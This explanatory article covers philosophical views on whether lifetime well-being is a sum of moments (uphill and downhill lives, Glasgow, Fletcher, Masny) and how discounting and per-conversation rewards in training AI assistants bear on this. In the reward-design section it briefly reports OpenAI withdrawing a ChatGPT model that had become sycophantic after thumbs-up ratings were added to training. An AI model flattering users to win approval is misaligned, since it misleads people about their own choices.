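# Values about whole histories: lifetime well-being, promises and reward design for AI assistants

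## Moments, lifetimes and rewards

A person's well-being is how good things are for that person, as distinct from how moral the person is or how much others benefit. Momentary well-being is how well a person is doing at one time, and lifetime well-being is how good their whole life is for them. Philosophers disagree about whether lifetime well-being is the sum of momentary well-being. A similar question comes up in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Designers usually express a goal as a total of step-by-step rewards, although some goals concern the whole course of events. Both questions arise for AI assistants, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning and which people consult about relationships, habits and long-term plans.

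### Two lives with the same total

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman compares two lives. One starts with poverty and a troubled youth, goes through setbacks in early adulthood, and reaches success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other goes from a blissful childhood and early triumphs to disasters in midlife and misery in old age. Velleman stipulates that the good and bad periods match, so that retirement in one life is exactly as happy as childhood in the other. Philosophers now call these the uphill life and the downhill life.

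In a passage from *Rethinking the Good* (2012) that Dorsey (2015) quotes in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Larry Temkin compares an uphill life with a downhill one, dividing each into five stages of twenty years. The stages of the uphill life are worth 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and those of the downhill life are worth the same amounts in reverse order. Both lives sum to 250, so anyone who judges a life only by its total must call them equally good. If the last stage of the downhill life were worth 12 instead of 10, its total would be 252, and the same person would have to call it the better life.

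Many people prefer the uphill life, and Velleman expects most readers to. The argument requires only that the preference be reasonable to entertain, because simple addition rules it out before anyone has looked at the lives. Cahn and Vitrano, in *The Trajectory of a Life*, think people should resist the preference because it plays down the advantages of early success and exaggerates those of late success. Accepting the preference does not settle whether lifetime well-being is a sum. Dorsey examines five explanations of why a life's shape might matter and argues that the best of them is compatible with adding.

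### Additivism, moment internalism and atomism

In *The Narrative Calculus*, Kauppinen (2014) distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. Additivism is the view that lifetime well-being is the sum of momentary well-being. Moment internalism is the view that momentary well-being depends only on what is the case at that moment, such as how much pleasure the person is feeling. Atomism combines the two views. An atomist scores each stage of Temkin's lives in isolation and adds up the scores. Kauppinen's example of an atomist is Fred Feldman, who holds that the value of a life is the total pleasure in it minus the total pain.

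Holism is the denial of atomism, and a holist can reject either part of it, additivism or moment internalism. Suppose two holists agree that the uphill life is worth 270 and not 250. One keeps moment internalism. On this view, the hard childhood is worth 10 whatever happens later, but the life as a whole has a further value of 20 that belongs to none of its stages. Velleman's position is of this type. The other keeps additivism but changes the value of the first stage. Because the early struggles led to the later success, that stage was worth 30 to the person, and the stages add up to 270. Kauppinen defends a position of this type. The two holists rank the lives the same way but disagree about whether a later event can change how well someone was doing decades earlier.

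Additivism does not require valuing moments before the whole life. It could be true even if the only way to value a moment were to value the whole life first and then give the moment its share, because the shares could still add up to the whole. Velleman rejects this version too, because dividing up the value of a life will not in general show how well the person was doing at each moment.

Other philosophers define atomism differently. Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, doubts that an exact definition is possible and lists three typical commitments: that momentary well-being is the more basic notion, that it depends only on the moment, and that the order of episodes makes no difference. On this account, someone who averages well-being across a life can also be an atomist. Temkin's two lives both average 50, but summing and averaging can rank lives differently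 when they differ in length. Adding a sixth stage worth 20 to either life would raise its total from 250 to 270 and lower its average from 50 to 45.

### States, histories and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the system's situation at a given step, here the current temperature. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is a number the system receives at each step, 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater more or less at random. Over many attempts, training shifts it towards behaviour that brings a larger total reward. The history, or trajectory, is the full sequence of observations and actions, for example 65°F, heater on, 67°F, heater on, 69°F, heater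 off.

The thermostat's reward is Markovian, which means that it depends only on the current step. A reading of 69°F earns a reward of 1 whether the room has been comfortable all day or was freezing an hour ago. A non-Markovian reward can also depend on earlier steps. For example, a designer could reward the thermostat only when the room is warmer than it was at the same time yesterday.

Giving a reward only at the end does not by itself make the reward depend on earlier events. A chess program can receive 1 for a win and nothing for any earlier move, and the reward is still Markovian, because the final position shows who won. The last stage of a life is less informative, because a final stage worth 90 could belong to the uphill life or to a life that stayed at 90 throughout.

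Adding up rewards corresponds closely to additivism, and using a Markovian reward corresponds closely to moment internalism. But momentary well-being is a fact about a person, if there are such facts, whereas a reward is a training signal that a designer chooses. A designer could therefore reject atomism about well-being and still use Markovian rewards for convenience, or accept atomism and use non-Markovian rewards.

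Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces it to 2004. The hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can usefully be understood as maximizing the expected value of a sum of rewards, where each reward is a single number that the system receives at each step. The expected value is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. According to the hypothesis, for any goal there is some reward whose expected total is largest when the goal is best served, whether or not pursuing that goal feels like collecting points.

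Not all researchers in the field accept the reward hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it as a dogma in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Bowling and colleagues prove which conditions a preference over histories must meet for Markovian rewards to represent it, without affirming or refuting the hypothesis outright.

### Discounting favours decline

In many applications the total is not a plain sum. Designers multiply later rewards by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If the factor is γ and the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the discounted total is

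r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

One reason to discount future rewards is that the rewards in a task with no end can add up to infinity. A discount factor below 1 keeps the total finite as long as the rewards are bounded. Discounting also gives more weight to rewards that come soon.

If the five stages of Temkin's lives are treated as rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9 per stage, the two lives no longer tie.

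| Stage | Weight | Uphill | Uphill, discounted | Downhill | Downhill, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10.00 | 90 | 90.00 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 30 | 27.00 | 70 | 63.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 50 | 40.50 | 50 | 40.50 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 70 | 51.03 | 30 | 21.87 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | 90 | 59.05 | 10 | 6.56 |
| Total | | 250 | 187.58 | 250 | 221.93 |

The downhill life scores about 34 points higher than the uphill life. Every stage of the uphill life would have to be about 18% better for the two to score the same. The gap is this large even though a discount factor of 0.9 per twenty-year stage is only about half a per cent a year.

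For every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, not only 0.9, the downhill life has the highest score of all possible orders and the uphill life has the lowest. Swapping any two stages in which the worse one comes first gives the better stage the larger weight, so the discounted total goes up. Repeated swaps of this kind turn any other order of the five stages into the downhill life.

This conflicts with the common preference for improvement and with a long philosophical tradition of temporal neutrality, the principle that the timing of a good or bad period does not in itself affect how much it contributes to a life. Dorsey finds this principle in John Rawls and in Henry Sidgwick, who held that "Hereafter as such" should count neither less nor more than the present. A neutral planner uses a factor of 1, which restores the tie at 250. A factor above 1 would put the uphill life ahead (at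 1.1 per stage the scores are about 328.4 and 282.1), but only by giving later stages more weight. The fifth stage would get the same weight whether the fourth had been better or worse.

### What the reward for an assistant covers

Companies that build AI assistants use rewards to adjust a language model that can already produce text. These rewards usually cover one response or one conversation, not months of a user's life. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. One common signal comes from a reward model, trained on human judgements to predict how good a piece of behaviour is. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further signal, and within days it withdrew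 the resulting model because it had become too eager to please. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, the whole history is one prompt and one response, with a single reward for the response and usually no discounting. Designers can model a conversation of several turns as a longer history, but what happens after the conversation still mostly goes unrecorded. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the human judgements come from single sessions and that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did.

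The discounting calculation does not describe how today's chat assistants rank lives, because their training seldom involves a history long enough to have a shape. It would matter if a designer extended the reward over months and kept the discount factor below 1.

### Consequences, order and relations between events

People who call an assistant's reward short-sighted may be making one of several complaints, and summing the reward over a longer period would help with only some of them.

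Often the complaint is about long-term consequences. Suppose that blunt criticism of a user's business plan lowers the user's well-being by 5 today and raises it by 20 three months later, while flattery raises it by 2 today with no later effect. A reward that stops at the end of the conversation favours flattery, but a plain sum over the three months favours criticism, by 15 to 2. The designer can therefore keep adding up well-being, but needs a longer period and some way of measuring well-being during it. A discount factor can reverse the result, though. At 0.98 per day, a benefit of 20 after ninety days counts for only about 3.2, which is less than the 5 lost today. Most of the examples in Anderson and colleagues are of this kind, such as an athlete who accepts discomfort in training for the sake of a personal record.

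Order is a separate matter. Each stage's number in Temkin's lives already includes the effects of earlier stages, so extending the period cannot separate the two lives. A person who still prefers the uphill life cares about how the same amounts are arranged. Improvement is one such arrangement, and Raibley lists others that philosophers have proposed. John Broome, for instance, mentions evenness. A life that stays at 50 through all five stages also sums to 250, and someone might prefer it to both of Temkin's.

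Some values depend on how particular events are related, not just on the amounts of well-being and their order. Velleman imagines a politician whose years of toil end either in an election victory or in a lottery win and early retirement. Suppose his well-being rises through 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in both versions. Velleman thinks that whether the toil was rewarded or made unnecessary can still affect how good the life was. Any formula that uses only the five numbers must score the two versions equally, even if it adds a bonus for improvement. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to know what happened and which event led to which. Similarly, whether handing someone twenty pounds today keeps a promise depends on what the giver said last month, which a record of both people's well-being today does not contain.

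## Whether improvement is better than decline in itself

Several philosophers think that Temkin's numbers and their order give us a reason to prefer the uphill life, whatever happens in each stage. They accept moment internalism and reject additivism, but they disagree about which feature of the order matters.

### The views as formulas

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the levels of momentary well-being at successive stages of a life, and let S be their unweighted sum, which is 250 for both of Temkin's lives. The philosophers argue mostly from examples and don't quantify their views, so the weights below are only illustrations.

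Michael Slote thinks that later goods count for more. In a passage that Dorsey quotes, Slote compares a politician who wins office after years out of power with one who wins the same office young and loses it for good. Most people would call the late winner more fortunate, and Slote attributes this to "a sheer preference for goods that come later". On this view, later levels of well-being get higher weights, the reverse of discounting. With weights of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, the uphill life scores 320 and the downhill life 280.

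Slote also holds that goods in the prime of life count for more than goods in childhood or old age. Dorsey treats this as separate from the thesis that improvement is better than decline, and a simple calculation supports the distinction. Suppose the prime runs from age 20 to 60 and every other stage gets half weight. The uphill life then scores 165 and the downhill life 185, because the downhill life's good years come earlier. If the prime ran from 40 to 80, the scores would swap.

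Frances Kamm thinks the pattern of improvement is itself good, even when the bad times did nothing to bring about the good ones, as when someone wins the lottery after a bad marriage. Masny points out in *The Shape of History* that Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century Austrian philosopher, had a general principle of this kind about value, which he called *bonum progressionis*. The simplest formula for this view adds a fixed bonus to S if the levels rise and subtracts it if they fall. A full version would also need a rule for lives that rise and then fall.

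Joshua Glasgow attaches the value to each change instead of the whole pattern. Glasgow writes that "It is bad to be worse off than you used to be", and that gains are good in the same way. The formula is

S + g × (the sum of all rises) − l × (the sum of all falls)

where g and l are the weights on gains and losses. The uphill life has four rises of 20, which add up to 80. If both weights are 0.25, it scores 270 and the downhill life 230.

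Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, defends a view called End of Life, on which momentary well-being contributes more to lifetime well-being at the end of a life than at any other point. The formula is S + e·xₙ, where e is the extra weight on the ending. Fletcher's argument starts with children who have life-limiting conditions. They die before reaching a prime of life and too young for long-term projects, yet it seems better for their lives to improve than to decline.

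| View | Formula for five stages | Uphill | Downhill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | S | 250 | 250 |
| Slote, later goods | x₁ + 1.1x₂ + 1.2x₃ + 1.3x₄ + 1.4x₅ | 320 | 280 |
| Slote, prime from 20 to 60 | 0.5x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 0.5x₅ | 165 | 185 |
| Kamm | S + 20 if rising, S − 20 if falling | 270 | 230 |
| Glasgow | S + 0.25 × rises − 0.25 × falls | 270 | 230 |
| Fletcher | S + 0.25x₅ | 272.5 | 252.5 |

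### Equal gains and losses leave only the two ends

Glasgow's formula simplifies if gains and losses have the same weight, k. Rises count as positive changes and falls as negative ones, so the shape of the life contributes k times the sum of all the changes:

(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₁

Every level between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The value of the life is therefore S + k(xₙ − x₁). A life that goes 10, 70, 30, 50, 90 scores 270, the same as the steady climb, although it includes a fall of 40.

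For anyone deciding about the future, the beginning is already fixed, so the term −k·x₁ is the same for every option. The options differ only in S + k·xₙ, which is Fletcher's formula with e equal to k. The two views therefore rank all possible futures from a fixed start in the same order. Their rankings can differ only when the lives being compared begin differently.

End of Life and Glasgow can therefore both rank a longer life below a shorter one even when the added years are good. Suppose the uphill life continues for a sixth stage worth 15. The extra stage adds 15 to the sum, but the life now ends 75 points lower, which subtracts 18.75 at a weight of 0.25, so both formulas give the longer life a lower score. Fletcher accepts this result for End of Life as correct, and mentions people who would give up some mildly good years to avoid ending in decline.

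The equivalence also affects what Fletcher's examples can show. In one, a dog owner must choose between two vets. One gives a painful vaccination halfway through the dog's life, which the dog forgets at once, and painless euthanasia at the end. The other gives a painless vaccination and painful euthanasia. Fletcher thinks the owner has some reason to choose the painless ending, and the example is a good one because a dog has no life story to spoil. But Glasgow can agree, because the loss from pain in mid-life is followed by an equal gain, while the loss from pain at the end is never recovered. The two views differ on pain in the dog's first days. Fletcher's formula makes it as bad as pain in mid-life, but Glasgow's makes it less bad, because the recovery is a gain and no loss came before it.

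It is less clear whether Glasgow weighs gains and losses equally. Fletcher quotes Glasgow's remark that "what goes for losses goes for gains, too", which shows that both matter but not how much. Glasgow also suggests that the value of a sequence's shape might always be less than the difference in momentary value between its first and last moments, and this limit is better evidence for equal weights. With equal weights, any k below 1 keeps the shape's value within the limit whenever the two ends differ. Unequal weights can break the limit. In a life that goes 50, 90, 50, for example, the two ends are equal, but the shape has a negative value if losses count for more than gains.

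So the limit fits equal weights for gains and losses. But Glasgow offers it only as a plausible possibility, and he also thinks the speed of a change matters, which the simplified formula ignores. Fletcher adds that some unusual cases make Glasgow's full view more complicated. If losses weigh more than gains, the formula becomes S + g(xₙ − x₁) − (l − g) × (the sum of all falls). This is the ending-and-beginning formula with an extra penalty for every fall. With g at 0.25 and l at 0.5, the bumpy life above drops to 260 and the steady climb stays at 270.

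### Making the beginning worse

A life can slope upwards because its later years are better or because its early years are worse. Fletcher imagines parents who know that their child's adult life will be pretty good whatever they do. They move from Nice Town to Underwhelming Town purely to make the child's early years less good, so that the child's life will slope upwards. In another example, someone goes home early from parties and reads slightly less enjoyable books for half a lifetime to give their own life an upward slope. If an upward slope adds to lifetime well-being, these people have some reason to act as they do. Fletcher thinks they have none, and concludes that an upward slope does not add to lifetime well-being.

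Glasgow answers that in such cases the early loss would always outweigh the benefit of the slope. Fletcher finds this ad hoc. If even a tiny loss of momentary well-being outweighs the slope, the slope seems to have almost no value, and it is a striking coincidence that the weights work out so conveniently.

The objection is decisive against a fixed bonus. If a life stays at 50 for five stages, lowering the first stage to 49 raises its score from 250 to 269, given a bonus of 20 for rising levels (counting a single rise as enough). The objection is much weaker against Glasgow's formula. The same change subtracts 1 and adds back only 0.25, so the life gets worse, as it would with any weight below 1. The shape of a life can still outweigh a larger sum in other comparisons. Temkin's altered downhill life, which ends at 12 and sums to 252, scores 232.5, while the uphill life scores 270.

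Fletcher would still object to the 0.25. Glasgow's formula gives the parents a reason to move to Underwhelming Town, though a better reason to stay, and Fletcher thinks they have no reason to move at all. The formula also gives some reason for consolation to someone who has forgotten the first half of their life and learns from a researcher that it was horrible. It would be odd for that person to find even a little consolation in the upward slope. End of Life avoids both results because it gives the early years their full weight.

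Glasgow's defence also depends on the length of a "moment". The calculation above treats twenty years as one moment. If each day is a moment instead, twenty years contain about 7,300 moments, so a day in the last stage of the uphill life is worth about 0.0123 and a day in the first about 0.0014. If the value of the shape must be less than the difference between the first and last moments, the shape of the whole life is worth less than 0.011, compared with a sum of 250, and could do little more than break ties. To make the shape worth 20 again, k would have to be about 1,800, but then spoiling a baby's first day would make the life as a whole better.

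Fletcher's view has a related problem, because he suspects that the end of a life lasts only hours. For the last day alone to add 20 to the uphill life, it would need an extra weight of about 1,600. With a modest weight, the ending would do little more than break ties, and Fletcher rejects a version of the view on which it could only break ties. A defender of either view could measure well-being over years instead of days, but would then have to explain why years are the right unit.

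Another question is when an improvement benefits the person. A decade of happiness is good for someone during that decade, but there is no obvious time at which having a life that improves is good for them. Campbell (2014), in *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, distinguishes two meanings of "shape". One is the course of basic goods such as happiness and knowledge, which Campbell thinks can affect how well someone is doing at particular times. The other is the course of the person's overall momentary well-being, which already includes everything good or bad for them at each time. If this second shape has value, it must be good for the person without being good for them at any time, and Campbell doubts that this is intelligible. Glasgow, Kamm and Fletcher all need lifetime well-being to include something beyond well-being at each moment, so they must either accept that something can be good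 for a person without being good for them at any time, or give up moment internalism.

### A weekend and a pleasure machine

If improvement is good across a life, it should be good across shorter periods too. Dorsey tests this with two weekends. In the lost weekend, someone has a great time watching football with a friend on Friday, drinks too much, feels very bad on Saturday and recovers slightly on Sunday. In the found weekend, the person drinks too much on Thursday, feels very bad on Friday and slightly better on Saturday, then has the same great time watching football on Sunday. The two weekends have the same highs and lows in a different order. If the days are worth 9, 1 and 3 in the lost weekend and 1, 3 and 9 in the found weekend, both sum to 13, but Glasgow's formula gives 11.5 for the lost weekend and 15 for the found one.

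Dorsey thinks the order makes very little difference to how good the weekend was, and counts this against both Slote and Glasgow. Glasgow accepts that the found weekend is better, but he would rather compare two years in which luck brings about every change. One begins in unemployment and loneliness and ends with love and a good job, and the other goes the opposite way. Kauppinen agrees that the improving year is better but does not think the improvement explains why.

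Fletcher replies that a weekend is only part of a life. The ending of a novel matters more than the ending of each chapter, and the ending of a life could be special in the same way. Dorsey anticipates this and imagines people who come into existence on Friday and cease to exist on Sunday, so that the weekend is their whole life. It still seems wrong to Dorsey to rank one of these lives above the other. Fletcher answers that it would be better for a life this short to end well, just as it is for a child who dies young. The two have different intuitions about a case that nobody has encountered.

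Dorsey gives another example, in which the order of events could not matter for any ordinary reason. Two people spend their whole lives attached to a computer that stimulates pleasure. One person's pleasure starts at zero and rises in equal steps twice a year, while the other's starts high and falls in the same steps. Dorsey finds it implausible that either life is better, and Kauppinen takes the example as evidence that order alone has no value. Glasgow thinks the illusory nature of these lives may distort people's judgements. Fletcher objects that the lives contain no pain, and finds it worse to end a life in pain than to begin it with an equal pain, even on a machine.

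Adding pain does change the case, but it also brings back our special horror of a painful death, which may have other sources. Of these examples, the pleasure machines come closest to isolating the order of levels, and they provide the weakest support for preferring improvement.

### Explaining the preference away

People may prefer the uphill life for reasons that do not make its order valuable. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Feldman argues that the shape of a life does not refute hedonism, his view that only pleasure and pain count. Kauppinen reports two explanations Feldman gives for why people think otherwise.

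One explanation is that people usually enjoy seeing their lives get better, and readers may add this hidden pleasure to the uphill life even though the two sums are supposed to be equal. Feldman supports this with a dilemma. If people notice the trend and enjoy it, the sums are not equal. If they never notice it, the trend can hardly have made their lives better or worse. Glasgow replies that Feldman has left out a case in which people notice the trend and care about it, but something else keeps the sums equal. Dorsey challenges the second half of the dilemma with a fallen celebrity who never thinks about past success and minds only being in prison now. Dorsey thinks the celebrity still lacks something that a person with the opposite history has.

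Feldman's other explanation is aesthetic. People may find "a sort of excellence, or beauty, or appropriateness" in the uphill life and mistake it for a benefit to the person living it. Fletcher replies that downhill lives often make excellent stories. Audiences love tragedies without wishing to live them, so they seem able to distinguish a good story from a good life. This reply is stronger against the idea that people are simply enjoying the plot than against the idea that they are responding to "appropriateness". Hardship that ends in reward may seem fitting whether or not the reward makes the life better for the person.

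Hersch and Weltman (2024), in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, look for the explanation in how a life appears to the person in the middle of it. Their example is Benjamin Button, F. Scott Fitzgerald's character who is born old and grows younger. Forwards Button ages normally, with 2 units of well-being in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 in young adulthood, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. Backwards Button lives the same stages in reverse. Both lives total 52 units.

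At any point in either life, it makes sense to want good things to come, to be glad that bad things are over, and to want as good a life as possible. These attitudes tend to favour Forwards Button, but none of them concerns the slope of a life. Suppose Backwards Button could switch to the other life after two stages. He would have 20 and 15 behind him and 10, 15 and 20 to come, for a total of 80. If Forwards Button made the opposite switch, his total would be only 24. Backwards Button therefore has good reason to envy Forwards Button's future, even if the two complete lives are equally good. The switch would make Backwards Button's life V-shaped rather than uphill, which suggests that he wants the better future and not the slope.

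Kamm's reply about slope is that each new period in a declining life adds something good but less than the period before, and it would be better if the amount added rose too. Hersch and Weltman answer that a rising amount is attractive because it brings more well-being. That is true for someone who can still change course, but it does not apply to the two Buttons' complete lives, which have the same total. For those lives, Hersch and Weltman's argument rests mainly on simplicity, since they can explain much of the preference for improvement without giving slope any value. They acknowledge that their explanation is compatible with slope having some value.

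They also argue that the uphill life gives cause for regret. Backwards Button loses a great deal, but Forwards Button misses out on just as much at the start, so their regrets should be equal. Glasgow can deny this because he holds that losing something adds to the badness of not having it. They also imagine a genie who offers to replace five past years of suffering with five years of happiness. It would be strange to refuse in order to keep an upward slope. But under Glasgow's formula with a weight below 1, accepting is better, so the example counts only against views that give slope a much larger value.

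### The shape of history

Masny asks whether improvement is better than decline for humanity as a whole. In the history he calls Improvement, people begin in hardship, go through a period of mixed fortune and end by flourishing. In Decline, the order is reversed. The same people could exist in both histories with the same levels of well-being, only at different times. Masny assumes that equality, knowledge, works of art and biodiversity matter in addition to well-being. Many people feel that a god deciding which history to create should choose Improvement. Wanting good things to lie ahead of us does not seem to explain this, because people would also hope that a civilisation that vanished long ago had improved rather than declined.

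Masny gives two examples in which he thinks the preference for improvement disappears on reflection. The first uses a world imagined by the philosopher Johann Frick, in which people, like mayflies, lay eggs and vanish without trace before the next generation hatches. In one version, storms and earthquakes gradually become rarer, so each generation does better than the last. In the other, they become more common. No generation affects any other, and Masny judges the two histories equally good. In the second example, traditions, languages and sciences stay the same while fruit and vegetables change from bland to delicious, or from delicious to bland. Masny again judges the two orders equally good. Kamm's and Slote's views, applied to history, would imply that improvement is better in both cases.

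The mayfly example is a problem for Brentano, whose principle covers value in general, but it is weaker evidence about individual lives. Glasgow objects to decline because a person ends up worse off than that same person used to be, and this never happens to a mayfly generation. Masny accepts that the right accounts of lives and of history could differ, but says the difference would need an explanation. It seems reasonable to explain it by the fact that a life has a single subject, who can gain and lose. The food example is harder to set aside, because a single person's meals could also get better or worse over eighty years, and the order seems to matter little there too.

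Masny's own proposal, the Conservationist Account, holds that people have a reason to preserve certain valuable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, even when they could replace them with something slightly better. This reason doesn't extend to everything valuable, such as a ten-dollar bill. He adds that it is bad in itself when people destroy or neglect the things they have this reason to preserve. On this account, Improvement is better than Decline only when people in Decline did more of this damage. Since decline usually involves such damage, improvement is typically better.

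To support this, Masny compares two histories of equality. In Found Equality, an unequal society becomes equal because it happens to discover resources that mainly help the worst-off. In Lost Equality, people start as equals and lose their equality through neglect. Masny thinks Found Equality is better because people in Lost Equality failed to preserve the equality they had. He doesn't count conserving something as good in itself, because then people would have a reason to create valuable objects just to conserve them later. In Glasgow's formula, his view gives gains zero weight and counts losses only when they involve the right kind of thing and someone is responsible.

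This creates a difficulty about Plateau, a history in which fortunes stay mixed. Improvement seems better than Plateau too, even if nobody in Plateau has lost anything. Masny replies that conserving a practice such as art or medicine means letting it develop. People who properly continued the fight against malaria would probably reduce the disease, so a long period without progress suggests neglect. This reply covers many real cases, but not a society that works hard on malaria for centuries and fails through bad luck. Masny has to say that such a history is no worse for its lack of progress. He says the same about decline due entirely to bad luck.

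The account can also rank one history below another in which everyone has less well-being, if the first involves enough neglect. Masny accepts this because he does not think well-being is all that matters. Unlike Kamm's view, his account never implies that making early generations worse off would improve history in some respect, so it avoids the problem of the parents who move to Underwhelming Town.

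Masny applies it to an imaginary resource, Compound X, which could raise living standards everywhere but would eventually run out. People could use most of it now and stagnate later, or introduce it gradually and improve steadily until the end. If the shape of history did not matter, either plan would be acceptable, other things being equal. Masny favours the gradual one because later generations need enough not only to survive but also to sustain and develop what is valuable in their culture.

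Masny thinks a similar account of individual lives is plausible but leaves its defence for another occasion. On this account, people have a reason to preserve things such as loving relationships and important projects, failing to do so makes their lives worse, and such failures are more common in lives that decline. Temkin's ten numbers would then not be enough to rank his two lives, because a fall from 90 to 10 could come from years of neglecting a marriage or from an illness nobody could have prevented, and only the neglect would count as a failure to preserve something.

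## How people judge sequences that rise, fall or end well

Much of the philosophical argument rests on judgements about which of two lives seems better. Psychologists and economists have collected similar judgements since the early 1990s, mostly about smaller things, such as dinners, salaries and painful medical procedures. In some experiments, people choose between future sequences. In others, they judge something they have been through, so faulty memory can affect their answers.

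### Choosing a sequence in advance

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Most (86%) preferred the French restaurant, and 80% of those wanted to go there in one month rather than two, as discounting predicts. But when the students who preferred the French restaurant could have both dinners, a month apart, 57% put the Greek dinner first. At least 37% of them must have given both answers, which no fixed weights for the two months can produce, because wanting the French dinner sooner implies a larger weight for the first month and having it second implies a larger weight for the second.

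The preference for improvement also depends on how close together the events are. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and one with friends. When the visits were to be this weekend and the next, 90% put the aunt first. With six months between the two visits, only 52% did. When both visits were about six months away but on consecutive weekends, 83% did.

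Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, point out that people might want to see the aunt as early as possible even if hers were the only visit. Dread is unpleasant while it lasts, so an additivist can count it as lower well-being during the wait. The aunt experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that order matters in itself.

Salaries are a harder case for the additivist. Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991), in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles*, found that 83% of respondents preferred a five-year salary rising from $23,000 to $27,000 to one falling from $27,000 to $23,000. If the salary changes by $1,000 a year, both add up to $125,000. At 5% interest, the falling salary is worth almost $900 more because the larger payments come early. Anyone who wanted their spending to rise could take the falling salary and save part of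 the early payments.

Loewenstein and Sicherman tested one explanation that wages are special, for instance because people associate them with productivity. A small classroom survey in *Better is worse, worse is better* fits this explanation. Students chose between receiving 200 yuan in 26 weeks and 300 yuan in 52 weeks, or 300 yuan in 26 weeks and 200 yuan in 52 weeks. The payments were not wages, and an overwhelming majority wanted the larger one first.

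### Good endings and even spacing

Loewenstein and Prelec also asked 52 museum visitors to rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, every possible order of five weekends, of which one was very enjoyable, two were moderately enjoyable and two were boring. If the three levels of enjoyment count as 2, 1 and 0, every order totals 4. The table gives the average ratings of six of the thirty orders.

| Order of weekends | Average rating |
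|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 2 | 7.32 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 6.81 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 6.11 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 5.60 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 2 | 5.34 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3.32 |

The steadily declining order ranked last of thirty, but the order that never declines ranked only fifth. The favourite, 1, 0, 1, 0, 2, ends with the best weekend and never has two boring weekends in a row. Fletcher's formula and the equal-weight version of Glasgow's can't explain why it beat 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 0, 0, 2, because all three orders have the same total, beginning and ending. Adding a penalty for each fall makes the fit worse, since the favourite has two falls and the others have one each. Glasgow and Fletcher make claims about lives and don't try to predict how people plan their weekends, but the ratings show that ordinary preferences about order involve more than improvement and good endings.

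Loewenstein and Prelec's own formula has a term for improvement and a term for even spacing. For each period t, they calculate how much enjoyment a perfectly even sequence would have provided by then and subtract what the actual sequence has provided. Call the difference dₜ. It is positive when the better part is still to come. The value of a sequence is

total + β × (the sum of the dₜ) + σ × (the sum of the sizes of the dₜ, ignoring signs)

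A positive β means the person likes improvement, and a negative σ means they like good things to be evenly spread. For 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, an even sequence with the same total would provide 0.8 per weekend. The differences between the running totals of the even sequence and the actual one are then 0.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 0.

When Loewenstein and Prelec fitted the formula to each person's ratings, β was positive for 40 of the 52 people and σ was negative for 35. β averaged 0.28 and σ averaged −0.13. At these values, each unit of positive difference adds 0.15 to the rating and each unit of negative difference subtracts 0.41. People therefore disliked decline almost three times as strongly as they liked improvement. On average, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.52 with the actual ratings. A discounting formula reached 0.38 if later weekends could count for more than earlier ones, and only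 0.08 if they could not.

People's preference for even spacing also leads to choices that no weighted sum can explain. Loewenstein and Prelec asked another 51 museum visitors whether they would rather have a French dinner on the first or the third of five Saturdays, eating at home on the others, and 88% chose the third. When both options also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, only 49% chose the third for the French dinner. The lobster dinner adds the same amount to both options in any weighted sum, so it should not have changed anyone's preference. An additivist could reply that another fine dinner soon afterwards changes how much a person enjoys the French one.

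### Remembering pain

People often judge a past experience roughly by the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end, a pattern called the peak-end rule. A related finding, duration neglect, is that the length of an experience has little effect on how good or bad people judge it to have been.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, describe an earlier experiment in which participants judged someone else's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, even though the second adds five minutes of discomfort to the first.

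| Discomfort ratings | Sum | Average | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

The extra period raises the total discomfort from 15 to 19 but lowers the peak-end score from 8 to 6. The lower score violates what Kahneman and colleagues call temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding pain to the end of an experience can only make it worse.

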